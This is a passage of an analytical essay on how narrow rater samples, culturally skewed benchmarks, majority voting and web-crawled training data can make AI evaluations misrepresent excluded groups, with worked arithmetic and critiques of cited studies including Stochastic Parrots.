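The object of analysis is the evaluation, including the announcement. The target is rural people's judgment, not their customs or dialect. The base knowledge is what the country's population thinks of the answers, since that is what the announcement claims to report. The de-emphasis is severe because rural judgments have no weight in the 90%, and the word "public" hides their absence. One alternative is to include rural raters in the test. A much cheaper one is to say "graduates in cities" in the announcement.

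A critic also has to establish the background conditions for the country in question. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) describes some that apply in many former colonies. A European language may be the main means of access to the courts, schools and government although much of the population does not use it, and internet access tends to favour men, city residents and people with more education and income. An online evaluation in that language would continue this pattern of exclusion. If instead all the raters were farmers and none were graduates, the sample would be just as bad and the announcement just as misleading, but in most countries this would be a sampling error without erasure, because there is no long history of ignoring graduates.

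In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) make a related case using the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's concept of "cultural imperialism," in which a dominant group establishes its own experience and culture as the norm. They argue that benchmarks can have this effect when developers treat one group's answers as neutral standards of right and wrong. They add that developers have little incentive to collect knowledge from Eastern or Southern regions, because data are expensive and this knowledge would not raise a model's score on a benchmark built around Western knowledge. The reasoning is plausible, but Branford and Kraft do not measure how often developers act on this incentive.

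They also warn that institutions may include marginalised communities while ignoring their own standards of success. In the example, the government could recruit a thousand villagers and have them score answers against a checklist that city graduates wrote. Counting the participants would not reveal the problem, just as it would not with raters who follow a client's rulebook. The erasure would now affect the villagers' criteria instead of their judgments.

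An evaluation and a chatbot can fail separately, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. A panel of graduates in the capital might happen to approve a chatbot that serves villages well and describes them accurately. Even a carefully balanced panel might fail to notice that a chatbot never mentions a small minority.

### Hard cases

Some communities do not want outsiders to record their practices. Smart and colleagues defend a right of refusal and cite cases in which Indigenous communities asked that nobody digitise their language and culture. *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), a paper on missing and murdered Indigenous people, puts this into practice. It deliberately excludes pages in Indigenous languages and posters in search and rescue groups from its analysis, and it takes care not to appropriate spiritual practices.

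Suppose a chatbot knows nothing of a village's rituals because the village has kept them private. Under the six components this is not erasure, though it would be if omission were the only test, because describing the rituals would continue an older pattern of outsiders taking knowledge without consent. The chatbot can leave the rituals out, but it would be wrong to say the village has none or to make some up. It might honestly say that the community does not share them. It is harder to decide who can refuse on the village's behalf, since its elders and younger residents may disagree. Villagers who refuse to have their rituals recorded may still want to take part in an evaluation, for example to have a say in whether a chatbot gives good advice about crops or medicine.

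A study that openly limits its claim to city users is a simpler case, because its base knowledge is what city users think. It doesn't need to include farmers, just as a translation doesn't need to include facts missing from the original. But its claims must actually stay within that limit. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at cities, yet they also use cities to stand for whole cultures. A reader who misses the acknowledgement will overestimate what they found.

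Honestly stating a study's limitations also answers criticism of that study only. If a company releases a chatbot nationwide because of a careful report on city users, critics should examine the release decision. If a hundred careful studies of a country all cover only its cities, each may be blameless, but the research as a whole still leaves out rural people. Critics would then have to direct the charge at whoever decides what to fund, and that charge is harder to make and easier to evade.

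The hardest case is an excluded group that would have judged the same way as the participants, so the coverage bias is zero. Tuchman gives a historical parallel from research on political communication, which mostly studied how men voted because researchers assumed that women voted like their husbands. Survey researchers often did not ask women for their opinions. If every wife in an election had voted like her husband, the forecast would have been right, but many people would still say that the researchers had wronged the women.

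Whether this is erasure depends on whether we are asking about the group's opinions or its standing as people whose judgment counts. The opinions, as they show up in the score, have lost no emphasis, because the alternative would give the same number, but the group has still lost standing. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists a wrong of this type as hermeneutical marginalization, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for structurally excluding a group from the practices that shape a society's shared ways of making sense of things.

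The argument from standing can't mean that every group must take part in every test, since no evaluation has the resources for that. It seems strongest when the same group is repeatedly left out, and when the test concerns matters on which its members have reason to want a say. No one can know that a group would have agreed without asking at least some of its members, and agreement on last year's questions may not hold for this year's. A developer who cites agreement as a reason for leaving rural people out therefore needs evidence from rural people, and needs new evidence when the chatbot or the questions change.

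## How a narrow sample changes the result of an evaluation

Coverage bias can change both the scores in an evaluation and which system ranks highest. But even a panel that includes everyone can give a distorted result if the questions suit only some of its members, or if the method of combining their judgments discards minority views.

### Who judges

*Total Survey Error framework*, a chapter of course notes on survey methods, defines coverage bias as the average for everyone in the sampling frame minus the average for everyone in the target population. The population average combines the people inside the frame with the people outside it, in proportion to their numbers:

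population mean = (1 − share left out) × mean of those included + share left out × mean of those left out

Subtracting this from the mean of those included gives the earlier rule as a formula:

coverage bias = share left out × (mean of those included − mean of those left out)

Even official surveys have some coverage error. According to the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Survey Coverage* (1990), the Current Population Survey missed an estimated 23% of Hispanic males aged 14 and over. If the people it missed differed by 10 points from those it reached on some question, the figure for that group would be off by 2.3 points. The error can be much larger when an online panel leaves out a whole section of the population.

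In a hypothetical country, 40% of a chatbot's users live in cities and 60% in the countryside. A developer choosing between two models asks an urban panel whether each model's answers are usable. In the last row of the table, only rural users' rating of model B changes.

| Model | Usable for urban users | Usable for rural users | Usable for all users | Coverage bias of the urban panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
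| A | 80% | 40% | 56% | 24 points |
| B | 70% | 60% | 64% | 6 points |
| B, if rural users like it less | 70% | 30% | 46% | 24 points |

The urban panel prefers A, by 80% to 70%, while the whole population prefers B, by 64% to 56%. The panel overstates A's usability by 24 points and B's by only 6, so B's true lead of 8 points appears as a lead of 10 points for A.

Whether the panel picks the wrong model also depends on the share of users who are rural. If that share is r, A's lead among all users is 10 − 30r points, which falls to zero when r is one third. With the same opinions in each group, an urban panel would pick the right model if a quarter of users were rural, but the wrong one if half were.

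In the alternative case, only 30% of rural users find B usable. Both models then score 40 points lower with rural users than with urban users, so the coverage bias is 24 points for each and cancels out when they are compared. A leads by 10 points with or without rural raters. A leaderboard can therefore be in the right order even when one group gives much lower ratings than another. The order changes only if the groups disagree about how the models compare, and by enough to outweigh the original lead.

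The scores are still wrong, however. The developer would believe that 80% of users find A usable when only 56% do. If the company requires a score of at least 75% for release, it would release A when A should have failed.

### Evidence that raters' backgrounds matter

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 1,484 Americans through Prolific, matching the US population by sex, age and race. On one of their four tasks, 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. With other traits held constant, Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25. Scores did not differ significantly between men and women or between levels of education. On another task, however, people with degrees rated the politeness of office emails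 about 0.14 points lower than people who had only finished high school.

Even in reading comprehension, where the questions have right answers, people with graduate degrees scored 6 points out of 100 higher than those with a high-school education. This is a difference in performance rather than viewpoint, so benchmark designers have no obvious reason to preserve it.

The differences over offensiveness are small for a five-point scale and may be less certain than they look. Each person rated about 50 comments. Pei and Jurgens allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some raters being stricter than others, so a few unusually strict people in a small group could look like a group difference. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the same ratings and allowed for both. No trait of the raters had a clear effect by itself. Most of the remaining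 effects came from the comments, such as how many hateful words they contained, although older raters reacted more strongly to those words than younger ones did. This result is a good reason to distrust the original effect sizes. It doesn't show that the groups judge alike, because the method, which Maurer and colleagues call conservative, is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero.

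Raters' traits may matter mainly in combination. In a second dataset, on hate speech, Maurer and colleagues again found no effect of any single trait, but older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Averaging across political groups would hide both patterns. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) also reports that combinations of traits help substantially in explaining how raters differ, whereas an earlier study that used one trait at a time found no benefit. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), however, concludes that such traits have little influence on predictions of an individual's ratings.

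Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer a way to reconcile some of these results. In three datasets on offensive language, no single trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Pairs of raters from the same group agreed about as often as pairs from different groups, with a difference of at most 3.1 percentage points. A single trait therefore predicts little about how any one rater will label a text. But averaging over many raters cancels out individual quirks and leaves the systematic differences between groups.

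A small share of the variation can also go with a large gap between averages. Suppose that 62.5% of one group call a text offensive, but only 37.5% of another group of the same size. The gap is 25 points, yet group membership accounts for only about 6% of the variation, because most of it is disagreement within each group. For coverage bias the 25 points are what matters. (If the next text divides the groups the other way round, the two errors cancel in the overall score, though both texts still have the wrong label for somebody.)

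Where raters live may affect their labels more than their age or gender does. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) examined whether raters considered tweets sexist. Neither gender nor age made a significant difference, but raters from Africa were much less likely to apply the label, with an odds ratio of 0.06. If the comparison group called a tweet sexist half the time, raters from Africa would do so about 6% of the time. However, 92% of the variance came from differences between tweets rather than between raters.

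None of this research measures the effect of living in a village. Maurer and colleagues used four datasets that record up to 19 characteristics of each rater. The characteristics they list include politics, income and moral attitudes, but not urban or rural residence.

### From different ratings to different rankings

Most studies of raters examine how people label single texts, but developers usually want to know which model is better. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk with two anonymous models at once and choose between them, then ranked 28 models from the results. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

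Some of the differences changed which model ranked first. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among older people in both countries. As in the invented example, a developer who tested only on young Americans would have picked the Mistral model instead.

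Some of the average shift must be due to chance, since many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. All three authors work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in evidence that the choice of participants matters. The modest figure for ethnicity is evidence against a strong version of the claim, at least within two rich Western countries. The study did not divide its participants by education or urban and rural residence.

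The most direct evidence that outsiders can reward a stereotype comes from a study of images. For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected over 65,000 judgments from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. Raters saw photographs and AI-generated images of six ordinary things, such as cars, cooking pots and storefronts, and said which regions each could have come from. People living in a region were more likely than outsiders to accept unremarkable photographs as coming from there. Outsiders were often more willing to accept generated images with stereotyped content, such as rural scenes and rudimentary buildings for Africa, or "meat-and-potato" meals for Europe. One European rater explained that African houses "were not developed".

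An image generator rated by outsiders could therefore score higher for the simplification that critics describe as erasure. The effect varied. Local and outside opinion was more mixed for generated images as a whole than for photographs, and location made little difference when people judged whether two objects looked alike. Each region had only 15 to 25 raters, so individual tastes could have affected the comparison.

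### What the test asks

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so the coverage formula applies to missing questions as well as missing people. If a model does worse on the topics a test omits, the score is too high for anyone who cares about those topics.

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) found that 28% of a sample of MMLU questions were culturally sensitive. For the study, 200 annotators examined 2,850 questions, 50 from each of 57 subjects, and marked those that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The share was 68% in the humanities but only 3% in science, technology and mathematics. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the cultural labels, and North America and Europe accounted for 84.9% of the regional labels. Translating the test doesn't remove this skew, since a Swahili version still includes a question about voting behaviour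 in the United States.

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the culturally sensitive questions, on the remaining questions, and on the full set. Averaged across languages, the models' ranks on the sensitive questions differed from their ranks on the full set by a total of 7.3 places, or about half a place per model. For the remaining questions, the total difference was 3.7 places.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. The culturally neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking more closely. The sensitive questions come largely from the humanities and social sciences, so a model might rise because it is good at those subjects, regardless of what it knows about the West. All the questions come from the original test, and Singh and colleagues point out that they added no new ones about particular cultures. Their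 results establish that the content is heavily Western, but not how the models would rank on questions written in Kenya or Peru.

The criteria for a good answer can be as narrow as the questions. OpenAI's HealthBench tests health chatbots on 5,000 conversations. For each conversation, doctors wrote a separate list of criteria worth −10 to +10 points each, and an automated grader adds up the points for the criteria an answer meets. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) applied HealthBench to Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot on sexual and reproductive health that a women's health charity built for an underserved community in Mumbai.

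The researchers selected 330 single questions, and the chatbot answered 244 of them. The grader gave these answers consistently low scores. Two Hindi-speaking reviewers on the research team then examined the answers and judged many to be medically accurate and suitable for Indian users.

| Question | The chatbot's answer | What the criterion required |
|---|---|---|
| What are the laws on breastfeeding in public? | India does not prohibit it and people generally accept it; a shawl can give privacy | US legal protections and variation between countries |
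| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | low-mercury fish common in India, such as rohu and katla | a list based on the US market |
| What does it cost to have an IUD fitted? | free in government hospitals; private fees vary | US insurance coverage and a price in dollars |
| Is it normal for a period to be two weeks late? | common causes, and a pregnancy test "if there's a chance" | an explicit recommendation to take a test if sexually active |

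Dey and colleagues explain that the last answer was deliberately worded to avoid presuming that the user is sexually active, given the taboos on premarital sex in India. They also found that many criteria called for long explanations, but the charity's users, some with limited literacy, preferred short answers with clear next steps.

These examples show that an answer can lose points for being right about the place where its user lives. They don't show how often this happens, because the paper doesn't separate the points the chatbot lost for local reasons from those it lost for omissions that would matter anywhere. A few of the paper's cases are less convincing. When a woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and wanted medicines or home remedies, the chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation and told her to consult a doctor. The criterion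 required examples of medication. Dey and colleagues object that the drugs require a prescription in India, but antidepressants require one in the United States too. Another case has more to do with ambiguity than with culture, since the chatbot read the "48" in a question about heavy bleeding as hours, while in the criterion it was the woman's age. The reviewers were also co-authors of the paper, and two other authors work for the charity.

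Much of the mismatch comes from evaluating a chatbot meant for one population with a test designed for another. If users anywhere in the world might ask about breastfeeding laws, it is reasonable to want the answer to mention differences between countries, but for women in Mumbai the same requirement gives credit for irrelevant detail. OpenAI developed HealthBench with health professionals from around the world, so their varied backgrounds were evidently not enough to prevent this. Dey and colleagues would keep the test and add checks that give credit for locally valid answers, which leaves open who should write those checks.

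Another option is to let raters ask their own questions. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models about subjects of their choice. Some groups were significantly more likely to raise certain topics, but people of varied backgrounds raised every topic. Excluding a group therefore removes some of its questions as well as its opinions, though other people may ask many of the same ones.

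The participants had also rated how important various qualities were to them, from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89. Ratings for whether a model should reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely. This fits the idea that a narrow sample does the most damage when the task concerns values. However, everyone in the study spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated.

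### How the judgments are combined

Researchers often reduce several people's judgments to one label by majority vote. Suppose that one user in five would see a problem with an answer, such as an insult that the others don't recognise, and that the developer draws raters at random from all users. With three raters, the majority flags the answer only if at least two of them see the problem:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

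With five raters, at least three have to see it:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 6%

Every user has the same chance of being a rater, so this sample has no coverage bias. A larger panel makes the problem less likely to appear in the result because it more reliably reproduces the majority view.

Majority voting also magnifies coverage bias. If the people who would see the problem in an answer are 20% of users but only 5% of the sampling frame, their weight in an average falls by a factor of four. But the chance that a majority of three raters flags the answer falls by a factor of fourteen, from about 10% to 0.7%.

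The same arithmetic explains why researchers use majority votes. Suppose a question has one right answer and each rater independently gets it right 80% of the time. A majority of three will be right about 90% of the time, and a majority of five about 94%. Voting suppresses a view held by one rater in five, which helps if the view is a mistake but does harm if it is a reasonable view from a different position. Researchers have to decide which kind of disagreement they have, and they can't do that from the votes alone.

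Information about the raters can help. Maurer and colleagues found signs that women rate comments containing slurs about prostitution as more offensive than men do, and suggest having many women from different backgrounds label comments with slurs aimed at women. In the image study, one person from each of the three regions judged every picture, so a majority vote on a picture of Southeast Asia would let the two outsiders overrule the local rater. For some generated pictures of a "storefront in Southeast Asia", the local rater said the picture didn't show a storefront, while the other two said it did. Hall and colleagues advise against reducing such judgments to a majority vote.

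If 20% of people would object to an answer, flagging it whenever any rater objects would catch the problem 49% of the time with three raters and 67% with five. But if each rater has a 5% chance of misreading a harmless answer, a panel of five would also flag 23% of harmless answers. Averaging the ratings reduces the effect of one rater's mistake but can hide disagreement. If 80% of people give a chatbot five out of five and 20% give it one, its average is 4.2, which could also mean that most people were mildly satisfied. Publishing each group's results beside the total would reveal the difference, if the groups are large enough and the evaluators recorded who belonged to each.

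### From the result to the finished system

A biased evaluation affects users most directly through the choice of which model to release. In the two-model example, the developer who trusts the urban panel releases A instead of B. As a result, out of every 1,000 users, 40 more people in cities and 120 fewer in the countryside have a usable chatbot. This can happen even if the developer doesn't prefer urban users, and readers can't tell from the published score of 80% that it has.

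Training can carry this bias into a language model's replies, because the standard scoring model depends only on the share of raters who chose each reply. Suppose that 70% of urban users prefer reply X to reply Y, but only 20% of rural users do. A scoring model fitted only to urban raters scores X about 0.85 higher than Y. If 60% of all users are rural, only 40% of all users prefer X, and Y should score about 0.41 higher. Training on the urban data therefore rewards the language model for giving the less popular reply, and it may give that reply to everyone.

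Adding rural raters would correct the direction of the reward, but a model that always gave reply Y would then disappoint most urban users. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats collecting feedback as an allocation problem, in which a developer with a limited budget and explicit priorities about whom the training should serve well decides which kinds of people should judge which comparisons. A developer who recruits through the most convenient channel also makes this decision, but without stating any priorities.

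The size of the effect on real products is less certain than the arithmetic. Pei and Jurgens warn that a classifier trained on White people's labels may underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black and Asian people, but they did not train one to test this. Other rewards and tests can also dilute the influence of any one panel. But if a developer repeatedly compares new versions using the same panel and keeps the winner each time, the influence of that panel's tastes can accumulate.

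Outsiders often can't estimate an evaluation's coverage bias. To do so, they need to know who the raters were, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers often omit raters' social and demographic background. They also need each rater's judgments, which they can't recover from a published majority label.

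## Hegemonic viewpoints and the stochastic parrots argument

The claim that narrow evaluation strengthens hegemonic viewpoints uses a term that goes back to the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who developed the idea in notebooks he wrote in Mussolini's prisons between 1929 and 1935. Gramsci wanted to explain how ruling groups in Western Europe kept power without constant force. He argued that schools, churches and newspapers spread the ruling group's outlook until most people, including those it disadvantaged, took it for common sense. A hegemonic viewpoint is therefore a socially dominant group's outlook that people treat as the neutral default. It need not be the majority's view. In a mostly rural country, the outlook of the educated class in the capital can be hegemonic.

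Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, used the word "hegemonic" to criticise the text that large language models are trained on. They did not define it, and they applied it to things as different as open white supremacism and habits of phrasing, such as calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" or speaking of women doctors as if doctors were normally men. Gramsci's sense of the word fits the phrasing better, since most institutions don't treat open white supremacism as neutral common sense. The paper is about training data rather than samples of research participants, so it supports a claim about narrow evaluation only indirectly.

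### From the web to a training set

Bender and colleagues trace how text reaches a model and argue that every stage favours people who are likely to hold the dominant view. The first stage is internet access, which is more common among young people and in developed countries. Developers also rely on particular sites. OpenAI collected the training data for GPT-2, a 2019 model, by following links posted on the discussion site Reddit. A 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. These figures and the models trained on the data are now dated.

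Moderation then drives some people away. Bender and colleagues cite research documenting several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while leaving the senders' accounts active. People who feel unwelcome may post less or leave, and those who remain supply a larger share of the text.

Some of those who leave write elsewhere, but a crawler may not find their writing. Some older adults in the United States and Britain, for example, discuss age discrimination on blogs, which they prefer to the big social media sites. Crawlers are programs that collect web pages by following links, so a blog with few links in or out is less likely to end up in a training set.

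Finally, developers filter what the crawler brings back. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled GPT-2's training data, Wikipedia and a collection of books. GPT-2's training data came from links shared on Reddit, so Reddit users helped to define good text for GPT-3. The filter removed a lot of gibberish, but nobody measured what else it removed. The makers of another dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex. This removed pornography and some hate speech, but also pages containing "twink", a word common on sites that gay people run for themselves.

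The effects of these stages multiply, as do those of the conditions for joining an online panel. If the members of a group write half as much online as other people, and a crawler is half as likely to find what they write, their writing has about a quarter of its proportional weight before any filtering. The paper's examples do not include rural people, but poor internet connections and sites with few inbound links would affect them in the same way.

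The evidence is stronger about who writes online than about what views they hold. Most Reddit users were young men, but that does not establish what they thought, and young people in rich countries are probably less traditional than average on some questions. Bender and colleagues cite some direct evidence from an investigation of GPT-2's training data, which found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums. They also state that misogynistic, ageist and white supremacist views are more common in English training data than in the population, but they cite no comparison of the two.

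### Amplification and value lock

A model can reproduce a skew in its training data or amplify it. Suppose 60% of the texts on some question take the dominant view. A model that reproduced this skew would give that view 60% of the time, while one that always gave the most common answer would give it every time. Bender and colleagues expected models to amplify biases and people to publish the models' output, which would then enter the training data of later models.

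The size of this loop depends on the share of people's own writing that takes the dominant view (h), the share of models' output that does (m), and the fraction of the next training set that models generated (a).

share in the next training set = (1 − a) × h + a × m

If h is 60%, m is 100% and a is 20%, the share rises from 60% to 68%. It stays at 68% in later rounds unless models write more of the web or people change what they write. A loop can therefore entrench a viewpoint without limit only if it affects people as well as data.

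Value lock is the risk that systems trained on past text will perpetuate older social understandings. Social movements change the language people use to describe events. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and created and updated articles about earlier shootings. A model trained before such a change would keep the old framing. Bender and colleagues thought that even large companies probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. They added that a movement the press ignores may never appear in the training data.

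The first of these worries has weakened. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo within 11 months of 2023 and early 2024, and developers now revise their models routinely. But frequent revision does not help models represent a movement that left no written record. A bias corrected in a large model may also persist in the small models that developers derive from it for phones and laptops, as Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) point out in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*.

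### From training data to evaluation

Bender and colleagues noted in 2021 that anyone who audits a model for bias has to decide beforehand which social categories might matter. The audits they reviewed generally started from characteristics that US law protects, such as race and gender as Americans understand them. Such an audit could find no bias in a model that demeans people by caste or describes village life as backward, because nobody would have sorted the answers by caste or residence.

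Automatic scoring can add its own bias. Researchers found that Perspective, a tool for detecting abusive comments, gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that mentioned marginalised groups. An auditor who relied on it might mark a model down for mentioning the groups the audit was meant to protect.

Besides coverage bias, this gives developers another reason to involve a variety of people, because someone has to know what to test for. This takes fewer people, since one well-informed adviser can point out a missing category, while estimating how a group would judge a chatbot requires a sample of that group.

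### Parrots and understanding

The paper is best known for its claim that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together according to how they combined in its training data, without reference to meaning. Bender and colleagues support this by noting that models did worse on tests of understanding once researchers removed superficial clues from the questions. They also argue that training text contains only the form of language, so a model has no access to what speakers mean by it.

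The claim is now a poor guide to what language models can do. By 2026, they were proving new mathematical theorems, some with proofs that a computer can check step by step. They could not do this by relying on superficial clues. These proofs don't settle whether a model understands the theorems it proves, which depends partly on what we mean by understanding.

The argument about training data holds whether or not language models understand text, because none of its premises about internet access, moderation, crawling and filtering depends on understanding. A crude program that only counted which words follow which would reproduce a skew in its texts, and a brilliant historian who had read only colonial archives might do the same. A model's ability matters more to the remedy, since a capable model may describe a minority's view well when asked, though the user has to know that there is another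 view to ask for.

### Critics, curation and later training

Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, endorsed most of *Stochastic Parrots*, including its section on training data, but thought it was wrong to focus on model size. The paper's subtitle asks whether language models can be too big, yet a small model trained on bad data has the same faults. Goldberg read the paper as showing that a large dataset is not enough to ensure diversity, not that large datasets do harm.

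It remains unclear whether smaller, curated datasets would be less biased. Bender and colleagues recommend collecting only as much text as developers can document. Documentation makes a bias easier to find but does not remove it. Curation can also raise a group's share of a dataset while reducing the amount of its text. Suppose a community wrote 0.1% of a trillion-word web dataset and 5% of a curated dataset of 10 billion words. Its share is 50 times larger in the curated dataset, but the model has 500 million of its words to learn from instead of a billion. The larger share might improve the model's default answers, but with less text, the model might learn the community's language less well.

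Other criticism concerned one-sidedness. Lissack (2021), in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, responded to a draft from December 2020 and called it advocacy presented as research. Lissack listed twelve unstated presuppositions in the draft, including that an action is fair only if it also benefits the worst-off, and complained that it described harms without weighing benefits. Goldberg objected that the authors assumed a model should reflect the world as they think it should be. For some purposes, a model should reflect language as people use it, including slurs. An abuse detection system has to recognise abuse, and historians may want a model of how people wrote, including their prejudices.

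One of several readers who replied beneath Goldberg's essay argued that the paper describes what could go wrong under stated conditions and does not prescribe how every model should behave. Goldberg accepted that this reading was possible. The same reader added that web text is not a faithful record of how people use language. That is a serious problem by Goldberg's own standard, that a model should reflect language as people use it, because moderation, crawling and filters remove some people's language. The published paper does discuss one case of benefits, automatic captions for deaf people, and whether giving up ever-larger models would sacrifice them.

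Lissack also asked who would do the curating, and warned that it could turn into censorship. Bender and colleagues suggest ways of consulting the people a system affects, but don't settle who decides when those people disagree. The same question applies to existing practice, because developers already curate their data, usually without explaining their choices to the people they disadvantage. For example, people had to choose the 400 forbidden words and decide that a link on Reddit was a sign of quality.

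Later training complicates the argument further, because it can change which views a model expresses. Zajko's *Autocompleting inequality* analysed developers' documents and concluded that training with human feedback reproduces some social hierarchies but reshapes or flattens others, with commercial motives mattering most. Feedback can also add habits that the training text did not contain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research on words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". Neither the training data nor the model's design explained the overuse, but it is consistent with the effects of human feedback. The people who give feedback can therefore increase or reduce a skew in the training data, so the data alone do not determine the views a finished model expresses.

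### What models carry

"Reinforcement" can mean that a model reflects a dominant view, that it shifts what its users write, or that it changes society over time. Each of these needs its own evidence. None of the studies below varied who rated or tested the model, so they can show whether models reinforce dominant views but not how much evaluation by a narrow group of people contributes.

*The silicon gaze*, by Kerche, Zook and Graham, is the largest test of the viewpoints a model carries. Between March and May 2025 they put 20.3 million questions in English to GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The questions covered 311 comparisons, such as which of two places was safer or had better bread, and the model had to reply with the name of one place. For each comparison of countries, the researchers asked about every pair of 197 countries twice, reversing the order the second time, which took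 38,612 queries. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the model chose the other country both times.

*New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (Kerche and Graham, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT was asked where people are smarter, it placed every high-income country in the top group, gave most African countries the lowest scores, and ranked Chad last. It ranked France first for bread and for being "artsy". Its rankings of neighbourhoods within London, New York and Rio de Janeiro closely followed existing social and racial divides.

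A ranking built from forced choices shows which way a model leans but not how strongly. When the researchers asked ChatGPT an open question about the best country in the world, it discussed several criteria and named several countries, though all were rich and most were Western. Some of the rankings may also partly reflect real differences, for example in safety. This explanation is much weaker for the ranking of bread, and the ranking of whole populations by intelligence repeats a colonial stereotype.

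Ties and refusals made up about 16% of the country comparisons. They were most common for insulting questions, such as those about stupidity or ugliness, and least common for questions about a society's safety or political stability. The researchers suspect that human feedback had trained the model to avoid insults. If so, the training reduced insults about individuals but left the hierarchy of places intact, since asking who is smarter still produced a ranking.

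There is strong evidence that this model's answers to questions in English reflect a dominant view, which is consistent with the skewed city descriptions and travel advice from other models. The researchers regard such bias as built into generative AI rather than an error developers can correct, but one audit of one model cannot establish that.

Models can also impose a dominant style on other people's text. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, took 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, of which 951 were in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English and the rest in American English. Five open models rewrote each text under three different instructions, which gave 22,350 outputs. The researchers then checked for 108 cultural markers, such as the Indian phrase "do the needful" and the Singaporean particle "lah", and calculated an erasure rate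 for each text:

erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the output) / markers in the original

The average was 10.26%. When the models were asked to make a text more professional and grammatical, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Qwen3-8B to 20.5% for Mistral-7B. All five models were similar in size, which supports Goldberg's point that size is the wrong target. Asking the models to preserve cultural voice reduced the average from 11.6% to 8.2%.

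The headline figure of 10.26% probably understates the loss. In a separate count for the "professional" instruction, the researchers report that the models removed 1,657 of 3,120 markers, or 53%. The models removed 71.5% of politeness markers, such as "Respected sir", and 37.1% of vocabulary markers. The researchers don't reconcile these figures with the lower one. A likely explanation is that the averages count texts without markers as zeros. The texts contained only 624 markers in all, so at least 866 texts had none.

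Low erasure did not always mean good rewriting, either. Qwen3-8B kept the most markers but changed the meaning most, by the researchers' own measure. No speakers of the three varieties judged the results. The study also has no human editors for comparison, and an editor in Delhi given the same instruction might also have cut "revert back".

### What users write

A model's rewriting matters less if people reject it. Agarwal and colleagues tested how people respond to suggestions as they write. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific. Each person wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. A randomly chosen part of each group saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept or ignore. The first food it suggested was always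 pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. Their average similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. A program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% of the time with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The email task did not involve food or festivals, so the suggestions seem to have changed phrasing as well as subject matter. Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

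Two groups can become more similar without either adopting the other's style, so the researchers also compared people who had suggestions with people from the other country who did not. Suggestions moved Indian texts 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' unaided style, and American texts 0.12 towards the Indians' unaided style. The claim that Indians came to write more like Americans depends largely on the difference between these two small effects. It is also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent although they came from only 118 people.

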